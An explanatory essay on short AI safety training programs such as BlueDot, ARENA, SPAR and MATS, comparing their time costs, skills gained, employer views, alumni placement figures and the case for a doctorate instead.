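# Short AI safety training programs as a fast route into AI safety work

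## What the programs are and how much time they save

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems through technical research on how they behave and policy on how companies and governments handle them. Since about 2021, several nonprofits have run training programs, lasting from a few days to a few months, for people who want to enter the field. Their main attraction is the promise of a faster route into direct work than a doctorate or long self-study. Direct work means a job or funded project whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI. Four of the best-known programs, BlueDot Impact, ARENA, SPAR and MATS, differ widely. For example, a BlueDot course is 25 hours of reading and discussion, while MATS is a full-time research post with a stipend.

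### What participants do

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit founded in 2022, has trained more than 5,000 people. Its courses are free and online, and most take 25 to 30 hours. Part-time participants spend about five hours a week for five weeks, split between reading and a two-hour live discussion with about eight others and a facilitator. The intensive version covers the same material in five days. BlueDot recommends starting with AGI Strategy, an overview of the incentives and risks in AI development (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most human intellectual work). Courses on governance and on technical safety follow. People who can code may then take a 30-hour project sprint, in which they make a small contribution of their own with weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert.

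ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning engineering to about 30 people at a time in London, in an office that several safety organisations share. It lasts five weeks, or four for those who skip the first. ARENA (2026) set out the syllabus in the call for applicants to its ninth round:

- Week 0 (optional): building and training simple neural networks.
- Week 1: building a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and studying interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network.
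- Week 2: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, including the methods that companies use to tune chatbots.
- Week 3: evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Week 4: a small research project, often a replication of a published paper.

Early in ARENA, participants spend most days working through set programming exercises in pairs. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. The program pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food.

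SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time remote program without a taught syllabus. Mentors propose projects, mentees apply to the ones they like, and the teams work together for three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and required no research experience. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gives the workload as 5 to 20 hours a week, so a mentee could put in about 65 to 260 hours in total. At the end, mentees present their work to staff from safety organisations at an online conference called Demo Day. SPAR told spring 2025 mentees to expect no pay, though the lighter workloads leave room for a job or a degree.

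MATS takes the most time. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on their own research project. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a separate research manager helps when a project stalls. They write a research plan and present their results at a closing symposium. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. For the round that starts in January 2027, the stipend is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS also covers housing, travel and weekday meals.

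MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue past the initial 12 weeks into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

People tend to take the programs in roughly this order, from reading to exercises to research, with ARENA and SPAR as alternative middle steps. ARENA lists MATS among the places its alumni go next. The order is loose, though, since MATS requires no earlier safety experience, and ARENA found that 8 of the 26 people who completed its eighth round had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. Similar programs include LASR Labs, Pivotal and PIBBSS, which train researchers, and ML4Good, which runs nine-day camps. Iliad (2026) also scheduled a three-week course in August for people who are strong in mathematics.

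### The argument for speed

The case for a fast route begins with short timelines, the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, an interview the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours recorded with its cofounder in May 2026, includes two forecasts of when AI systems will automate AI research. Jack Clark of Anthropic put a 60% chance on this happening by the end of 2028, and forecasters Todd spoke to gave about a 10% chance of it beginning in 2026. Todd thinks that once it happens, five years of AI progress might fit into one.

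If so, the years before that point matter most, because people can still influence how companies build these systems and what governments require of them. Afterwards, events may move too fast, or AI may do the safety research itself. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that a doctorate takes three to seven years. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, well past Clark's date. The last step in the argument is that AI safety employers care little about degrees and a lot about evidence of good work, so someone who can produce that evidence within months should skip the doctorate and start. Todd's advice for changing career in months is to do a few readings and a BlueDot course, then ask people at target organisations what they need, apply widely and build a piece of work to show.

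The argument is strongest for someone whose doctorate would serve only as preparation, on a topic unrelated to AI risk. It gets weaker as the thesis gets closer to safety research, and it depends on short programs producing people with the skills that are in short supply.

### The case for longer training

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, doubts that short training programs are a fast route into one important role. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan helped to draft, Gleave argues that the field has too few research leads, who come up with research ideas, drop the bad ones and decide how to respond to results. They need research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, which Gleave thinks typically takes around five years to acquire.

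He attributes this to feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone finds out only about twice a year whether their judgement was good. An experienced adviser can often tell immediately whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one every week gets feedback every week. A doctorate also comes with three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky lines of research. Junior employees rarely get that freedom because they mostly carry out other people's plans.

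Gleave concedes that a doctorate isn't the best preparation for most roles and that engineers learn faster on a good team. He also accepts that the option "looks unattractive" if transformative AI is likely within five years, but if it is ten years away, a new research lead would still have about five years to contribute. Some readers were harsher about doctorates, and one argued that many of them teach bad methods and obscure writing. A reply in the same thread defended academic training for drilling students in basics such as comparing against a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals, and said that safety research by people without a doctorate or close mentoring often lacks these.

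MATS provides some of what Gleave wants. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and MATS promises twice that. But the mentoring lasts 12 weeks, or about 15 months with the longest extension, which is far short of five years.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, offers another defence of long training, arguing that people shouldn't treat a median forecast as a deadline. Its example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was then July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's conditions. Excluding that 9% raises the chance of AGI after January 2029 to 45% (41/91). So even if all work after AGI were worthless, a six-year delay would leave 45% of a career's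 expected value, and it would be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective.

The same calculation works for other forecasts. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving, and that only work done before it arrives counts. How much useful work is lost to a five-year delay then depends on how long the cumulative chance of arrival takes to reach one half.

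| Years until the chance reaches one half | Expected working time left after a five-year delay | How much better the training must make the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 24 | 87% | 1.2 times |

Clark's 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 corresponds roughly to the two-year row, if useful human work ends at that point. A commenter under Gleave's post thought it plausible that a doctorate triples the quality of someone's research, because a few researchers account for much of the value. That would justify the delay in every row but the first, but this conclusion depends on the tripling, which is a guess.

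The table also leaves out any work done during the five years of a doctorate. The 80,000 Hours adviser points out that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, and some of it is safety research that others use. The adviser prefers to think of a doctorate as an entry-level research job, apart from a year or two of classes in American programs, and expects personal fit to matter more than timelines. But the adviser concedes that academics have a harder time working on the most advanced models, and that it seems like a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether one can go straight into a job. One reader objected that forecast timelines had been getting shorter, so a doctorate should make sense for fewer people than before. That seems right, and it is compatible with the adviser's point about fit, because a doctorate can still make sense for people who are an especially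 good fit.

How far it rises depends on which forecast one believes, and forecasts differ by decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

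This is a much higher bar than automating AI research, so the panel and Clark could both be right. The panel may have underestimated near-term progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also moved its dates slightly earlier.

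Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that people should consider their career stage when choosing which to plan for. A new graduate has little influence to use now, unlike a senior government official, and so may do more good by preparing for the slower scenarios.

### Kairos's estimate of time to impact

When Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, started in mid-2024, it expected the best people it supported to need about 1 to 3 years to have an impact, and it considered redirecting much of its effort as a result. It now believes they need around 5 to 9 months (Kairos, 2026).

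The estimate covers only the participants Kairos judged most promising. Kairos suggests these might be the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its program for organisers of university groups. SPAR expected to take well over 500 mentees in its latest round, so the estimate would apply to perhaps 50 of them.

Kairos based its estimate on what these people had done recently, which showed many moving into safety work unusually fast compared with the field's early days. It mentions several lines of evidence but published no sample size or response rate, and it didn't define when the measured period begins or what counts as impact. If staff judge promise partly by how quickly someone starts, the estimate will be too short. The estimate also appeared in an announcement of $50 million in new funding and a hiring round, where good news is expected.

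Kairos gives the programs little of the credit for the change. It thinks people feel more urgency, so more of them drop out of university for direct work or leave well-paid jobs to retrain. The time has fallen mainly because participants accept more risk, and people who can't take that risk shouldn't expect to make the move in 5 to 9 months.

### From application to finish

Program lengths also don't include the time between applying and starting. Applications for ARENA's eighth round opened on 24 February 2026 and closed on 8 March. A coding test ran from 19 March to 5 April, and interviews from 6 to 10 April. Applicants received decisions on 15 April, and the course ran from 25 May to 26 June. The five-week course ended four months after applications opened. Participants guessed that they could have learned the material alone in just under ten weeks, so someone who started studying at that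 pace when applications opened would have finished before the course began.

| Round | Applications opened | Decisions | Program | Opening to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 | 24 February 2026 | 15 April | 25 May to 26 June | 4 months |
| SPAR Spring 2026 | 17 December 2025 | 2 to 6 February | 16 February to 16 May | 5 months |
| MATS Summer 2026 | 16 December 2025 | mid-March to early April | June to August | about 8 months |

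MATS has the longest wait. The first form takes an hour or two, but reference checks, tests and interviews run from late January through March. MATS's *Summer 2026* says the extension begins about two weeks after the main program, so a fellow who applied when applications opened would finish the extension between March and September 2027, 15 to 21 months later. Most applicants can keep working or studying while they wait, so they mostly lose calendar time, which is what matters if timelines are short.

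A rejection adds months to the time it takes to finish a program. Someone MATS rejected for summer 2026 could apply by 7 June for the autumn round, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December, and finish about three months later than planned. After a second rejection, the next chance was the winter round, which is scheduled to end on 10 April 2027, almost 16 months after the summer applications opened. The gaps used to be longer because autumn 2026 was the first autumn round, part of MATS's move to three rounds a year. At ARENA, a person who missed the eighth round and got into the ninth would finish on 6 November instead of 26 June.

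Taking a second program adds about as much time as being rejected from the first. An ARENA participant who applied to MATS by 7 June, two weeks into the course, could finish the autumn round in December, a little over nine months after applying to ARENA. One who waited until the course ended would join the winter round and finish more than 13 months after applying to ARENA. An extension brings the total to 20 to 26 months, though by then the fellow is doing funded safety research, which is itself direct work. A doctoral student writing a thesis on AI safety is also doing direct work, so the short route saves the most time compared with a doctorate in another subject.

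## What participants can do at the end

ARENA mainly teaches technical skill, while research taste is the hardest thing to learn at MATS and SPAR. Most of the evidence about technical skill comes from participants rating themselves. Employers are the main source of evidence about research taste, and they doubt that anyone can show much of it in three months.

### Technical skill

ARENA ran its eighth round in May and June 2026, and surveyed the 26 people who completed it before the first day and again on the last day. They rated their own competence from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. ARENA had surveyed the 29 participants of its seventh round, which ran in January and February, in the same way.

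| Topic | Average self-rating, ARENA 7.0 | Average self-rating, ARENA 8.0 | Weeks to learn alone, 7.0 | Weeks to learn alone, 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The eighth round's estimates add up to 9.6 weeks and the seventh's to 9.4. The fair comparison is with four weeks of teaching, because ARENA spends one week on each of four topics and the fifth on a project. The estimated saving also varied by topic. Participants in the eighth round thought they had fitted 3.3 weeks of reinforcement learning into one week, but only 1.3 weeks of evaluations. Evaluations still had the largest rise in self-ratings, so a large rise doesn't mean the course was hard to replace.

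Answers about specific tasks are easier to interpret. In the eighth round, average confidence in building a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves the top score. Average confidence rose from 2.9 to 7.6 for programming an agent that learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and from 5.0 to 8.1 for designing an evaluation of a language model. Most people therefore leave ARENA fairly confident that they can build small versions of the field's standard tools.

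These are self-ratings rather than test scores, so they don't show whether participants can actually do these things. Everyone who finished answered, so the averages don't come only from satisfied participants. But people who have just spent five weeks on a course have reason to feel that they improved, and their idea of what a 4 or a 7 means can change as they discover how large a subject is. To check for this, ARENA asked participants afterward how accurate their first ratings had been. In the eighth round, most said accurate, a significant minority said too low, and two said too high. In the seventh, the answers split about evenly. These answers are mildly reassuring, but they are also self-assessments.

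There was also no control group of similar people who didn't take the course. Twelve of the 26 participants held or were pursuing doctorates, and ARENA chose its participants from 571 applicants partly for their Python skills. They could already do a lot when they arrived, and would have learned something in five weeks without the course. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so testing participants on the course material at the start and end seems like an easy improvement.

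The self-study estimate also assumes that people would have finished the material on their own. ARENA puts its exercises online, so anyone can try to work through them alone. But one participant in the eighth round said ARENA's main benefit wasn't speed but that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. For people who would have given up partway through, the 9.6-week estimate understates the course's benefit.

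ARENA's estimates may be too high for a disciplined person with good AI tools. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that language models help newcomers learn a field much faster than before. The estimates only partly fit this. The figure for interpretability fell over three rounds, from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 to 2.4, but the figures for neural network basics and reinforcement learning rose between the last two. The intakes also differed, and in groups this small a few people can change an average a lot. Seven people in the seventh round had at least a year's experience as software engineers, compared with four in the eighth.

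The course has gaps too. Several participants said they got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises. In the evaluations week, some learned to build an evaluation but weren't sure how to tell whether it was good, which is already a question of research taste. They wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

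### Research taste

Nanda, in *My research process*, defines research taste as the judgement behind any research decision without an obvious right answer. This includes which problem to work on, which odd result to pursue, and whether an experiment will settle anything. He thinks people mostly learn taste, but slowly, because feedback takes a long time, as Gleave also said. He adds that people get better at designing experiments sooner than at choosing projects, because an experiment can return results within hours or days.

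Like Gleave, Nanda thinks a mentor speeds this up. He recommends that juniors predict their mentor's answer before asking and, when they get it wrong, work out what the mentor knew that they didn't. He also has them repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words to expose misunderstandings. The goal is for them to choose questions, spot dubious results and drop failing ideas on their own.

Fellows get plenty of practice at small decisions in twelve weeks, but very little at choosing a problem, which is the biggest decision. Most MATS fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, so they choose a problem about once, with help. They also arrive with some of the research taste they show at the end. For its winter 2027 round, MATS assesses applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical skill, so a fellow's judgement may impress an employer partly because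 MATS selected for it.

Mentors' opinions are also less reliable than the advice to imitate them suggests. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. When they scored alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their differences in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

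The proposals may have been unusually similar in quality, which would lower agreement. Even so, a fellow who learns to predict one mentor has probably learned some of that mentor's opinions along with good judgement, so it seems wise to get feedback from several people. The benchmark is also an example of what a fellow can produce, since Baig worked on it in the Anthropic Fellows Program with two Anthropic researchers as coauthors.

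### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they need. They said three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A good MATS project shows what a fellow can do with support from a mentor and a research manager.

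Employers are short of supervisors, so even those with money to spend tend to hire people who need little help. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior staff. Some larger organisations had room to supervise more people but couldn't get the positions approved.

Interviewees also wanted some skills that are hard to learn in a short research project, such as navigating a large production codebase and coordinating with other teams. Building safety measures into products at the leading AI companies usually takes years of engineering experience, and the companies fill those jobs largely from their own staff. For policy jobs, the main gap was first-hand knowledge of how government works, which people get by working in government. MATS interviewed fewer people about policy, so that finding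 deserves less weight.

The same interviews also support the short programs, because technical teams most wanted "Iterators", MATS's name for researchers who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. An Iterator can start with modest research taste because someone else on the team has already chosen the problem. A fellow who has spent three months working on a mentor's agenda has been doing much the same job.

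A fellowship also lets employers see how a candidate works over an extended period. Interviewees trusted having worked with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Three months can therefore be long enough to show that someone would be good in a supervised job, even when it is too short to prove that they can work independently. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering taste, speed, communication and independence.

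It's less clear how many supervised jobs there are, since each one requires supervision, which employers are short of. The interviews don't settle this. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, doesn't report how many people said what, and chose the organisations itself. The complaint about three-month projects is somewhat more believable because it reflects badly on MATS's main program, although it also supports funding a longer one.

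### The MATS extension

MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months. To qualify, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work from the first 12 weeks without knowing who produced it. MATS expects extension fellows to work very independently. For the winter 2027 round, the extension pays $7,680 a month, a fifth more than the main program.

Acceptance into the extension does little to distinguish a fellow. MATS says it accepted roughly 80% of applicants in recent rounds, and its winter 2027 announcement gives a figure above 80%. Since about 75% of all fellows continue, more than nine in ten probably apply. MATS also bases its decision on the same few months of work that employers find too short, so employers will learn more from what a fellow does during the extension than from acceptance itself.

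The most detailed results are old and come from MATS's study of its extension from April to July 2024. At that time, the main program lasted ten weeks, the extension lasted four months, and fellows had to find their own funding. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants to the extension. Almost all of them wanted to continue because their research had only just gained momentum and was far from publishable. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS in which fellows produce work that outsiders can judge.

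About 75% of participants published a paper, a blog post, code or something similar. MATS reports a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole group. The figure for the whole group could therefore be as low as 43%. Equal shares of fellows fell short of their own goals, met them and exceeded them.

Mentors were less available during the extension, so it tested independence better than the main program did. Former fellows advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence and to find collaborators early. Some felt isolated. Fellows had more technical difficulty with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming, which fits the idea that courses like ARENA teach the easier part.

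Half of the 36 answered a follow-up about five months later. Of those 18, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and 3 were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. People who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. Today's fellows get longer extensions with funding, so they may well do better, but the recent figures cover admission and don't measure how fellows perform.

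In August 2026, MATS announced a still longer option, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. Its reason was that foundational safety problems often take years of concentrated work. One track is a two-year research post for people who would otherwise do a doctorate or a postdoc. Another helps researchers from nearby fields move into AI safety, but isn't meant for people new to research. So MATS seems to agree with Gleave that leading an ambitious research agenda takes much more than 12 weeks.

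### AI and junior technical work

MATS's interviewees wanted to hire Iterators, but they expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Most of the technical organisations also thought that "Connectors", who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years.

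After only a year, one large employer already fits the forecast. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents grew. Its hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), citing the full study, reports that since early 2025 juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

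These figures are proportions, and the company tripled in size. If the technical teams tripled too, the number of junior staff doubled. The number of new junior hires will have fallen unless technical hiring also tripled. The source also warrants caution because Anthropic sells the agents in question and was preparing to list on the stock market. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes outside researchers questioning the study's motives and framing. The figures also cover all technical staff, most of whom don't work on safety.

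Reports disagree about how much AI is hurting entry-level workers in the wider job market. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that American software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20%. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, described research in which startups built around AI did 15% less entry-level hiring than other startups. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford economists also found the effects of AI concentrated in entry-level jobs. But TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reported a conflicting result in September, and Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, reported that AI was not the main or only cause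 of graduate unemployment. The developer figures seem more relevant to ARENA and MATS participants, because software developers resemble them more than graduates in general do, but none of these reports separates out AI safety jobs.

AI's current abilities are stronger evidence for the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, roughly what MATS will pay a winter fellow for 12 weeks. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Still, an Iterator's job is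 also to run experiments on a problem that someone else has chosen.

AI is weaker at choosing what research to do, though it is improving. Baig and colleagues also tested models on their 92 pairs of proposals. The best model in August 2026 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them 77% of the time. Because the set is small, each model's score could be off by about 10 points. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

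*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) concludes that the field should stop funding the capacity to run experiments, because the bottleneck is now turning vague worries into precise questions. That goes too far if people also need technical skill to direct AI well. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that the AI did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. Someone who has built a small transformer by hand is probably more likely to notice when an agent has built one badly, even if no employer would hire them to build one themselves.

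A harder problem is how juniors will acquire taste. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, argues that developers used to gain judgement by doing thousands of routine tasks, which agents now do. Nanda's advice to start with coding and running experiments has the same problem, because agents can do that work too. But if taste is slow to learn because feedback is slow, agents that finish an experiment in a day could let a fellow test many more ideas in 12 weeks, provided the fellow chooses the ideas and works out why they failed. Participants in ARENA's eighth round seem to have noticed the change, since working with coding agents was among their most frequent requests for new material.

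## Where alumni work afterwards

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, while six of the 26 people who completed ARENA's eighth round had a job in the field lined up when they finished. That gap is a poor guide to which program is better, because MATS counts people months or years after the program and ARENA counted them on the last day. The programs also count different groups of people and define success differently.

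| Program and date | People counted | Response rate | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early to mid 2024 | Alumni of the first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 | 46% (72 people) | Working or interning on alignment, or researching it independently | 78% |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | None given | "Working on AI safety/security" | 80% |
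| ARENA, June 2026 | The 26 people who completed the eighth round | 100% | A confirmed full-time job in AI safety, starting within four months | 23% |
| Kairos, 2026 | Everyone who had been in any of its programs, including SPAR | No survey | A full-time role at a core AI safety organisation | About 80 people |
| BlueDot Impact, late 2026 | "Graduates" | None given | An "impactful role" within six months | 25% |

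### MATS

The 2024 survey is old, but its method is the clearest of those behind the MATS figures. Its 78% combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with 29% who were researching it independently. MATS doesn't report how many of the independent researchers had funding, and unfunded research isn't direct work. Some respondents also seem to have still been in training. The replies MATS picked as representative include one from a first-year graduate student and one from someone doing a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program.

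The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. MATS had roughly 157 alumni at the time, and about 56 of them said they were working on alignment. The true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer, so the survey's 78% is probably too high.

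Some alumni had difficulty finding a job. Of the 72, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Job recommendations would help, according to 39% of respondents. One had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

In the survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Some of those posts may be good research, but LessWrong has no peer review, so an employer can't infer much about quality from the 68% figure.

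"Working on AI safety" can mean more than having a job at a safety organisation. In MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension, 61% of the fellows covered were working on AI safety full-time, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent research, and 22% were doing doctorates.

The more recent 80% figure comes from MATS's advertisements for new applicants. In autumn 2025, MATS applied it to people who had finished before 2025 and added that 10% of them had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. Security wasn't part of the 2024 definition. A few months later, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the field, but didn't include the 2025 cutoff. The cutoff matters because about three quarters of recent fellows go on to MATS's own extension, so they could count as working in AI safety while MATS is still paying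 them.

Neither advertisement explains how MATS got the 80% figure. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the figure comes from that search, it should be more reliable than the survey, since it would include people who didn't respond.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, a response rate of about 27% if it asked all of them. The accompanying analysis puts the share of respondents working at AI safety nonprofits or companies at 50% to 80% or more, and treats this as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. However, its breakdown by cohort gives 83% to 100%, so it must have used two definitions. Almost a third of the 106 people in that breakdown came from the eighth cohort, which had finished its main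 program only that summer, and many of them had gone on to the extension.

Together, these figures make it likely that most MATS alumni stay in the field in some form. They don't show how many have a salaried safety job, which is what most people considering the program want to know.

### ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot

All six ARENA participants with confirmed jobs had their offers before the course began and used it to prepare for those jobs. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from spending five weeks in an office full of safety organisations. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was aiming for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity.

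ARENA had no new placements to report on the last day, as one would expect of a five-week course. A survey six or twelve months later would be much more informative. It would need to separate the eight participants who came from AI safety work or another fellowship from the rest, because some of them would probably have stayed in the field anyway.

SPAR has no separate placement figure. The closest is from Kairos, which runs SPAR and counts about 80 people in full-time roles across all its programs, including its support for university organisers and short workshops. Kairos had an AI agent use its records of past participants to search for those who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and kept only those at organisations they considered focused on reducing AI risk.

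Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on who replies. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it probably is, since a search will miss people with little public information about their jobs. But Kairos didn't publish the total number of participants, so nobody else can work out a rate. The count of 80 would be 16% if 500 people had been through the programs, and about 5% if 1,500 had. SPAR's latest round alone was due to take more than 500 mentees, about five times as many as when Kairos took it over, and they had hardly had time to find jobs. Many participants are also students who may not want a full-time job yet, so a low rate wouldn't necessarily mean that SPAR had failed them.

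BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define an impactful role or say whether the role must be full-time, paid or in AI safety. Some of the roles may be in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. BlueDot doesn't say which years and courses the figure covers, how many people it asked or how many answered.

The 25% figure for BlueDot alumni probably relies on a broad definition of AI safety work or applies to a smaller group, such as recent graduates who answered a survey. BlueDot now counts more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of them would be 2,500 people. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, puts the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. If all 2,500 worked full-time in AI safety, they would fill most of the jobs in the field, which is hard to believe.

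### A dataset of nine fellowships

The programs' own figures cover one organisation at a time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (April 2026), a review of what was known about hiring in the field, discusses a broader analysis by Chris Clay, who went through the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships. These included MATS, GovAI and ERA, which lead to technical research or policy jobs, and Tarbell, which is for journalists.

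Clay's rough estimate is that about 80% of these people work in AI safety, close to MATS's figure for its own alumni. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because Clay extracted the data with AI tools and judged each case by eye without a formal definition of AI safety work, and because MATS fellows make up a third of the dataset. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the true share across all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80%, and is probably lower for short or remote programs.

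The dataset is more useful for tracing how people move between fellowships, because tracing those moves takes less judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand, 72 did one afterwards, and a few did both.

| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
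| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

About one person in nine went from one fellowship to another. Clay thought this looked inefficient, since these programs are supposed to lead to jobs. One reader replied that a fellowship provides funding and mentoring for a career change, and that some people will need six months of that support while others need three. That seems fair, but a placement rate that counts a second fellowship as success will overstate how many people have finished changing careers.

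The "before" column shows that seven in eight fellows had not done an earlier AI safety fellowship, so applicants can get into the later-stage programs without doing the others first. Clay found 13 people who moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven who moved between ARENA and MATS. These numbers are small compared with the 218 MATS fellows, though some profiles may leave out a part-time or short program.

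### Alumni at frontier AI companies

Some alumni go to frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them join safety teams. Clay estimated that another 4.5% of the fellows, about 30 people, worked at these companies outside an explicit safety team. The estimate doesn't separate people who make models more capable from those who work in, for example, policy or security.

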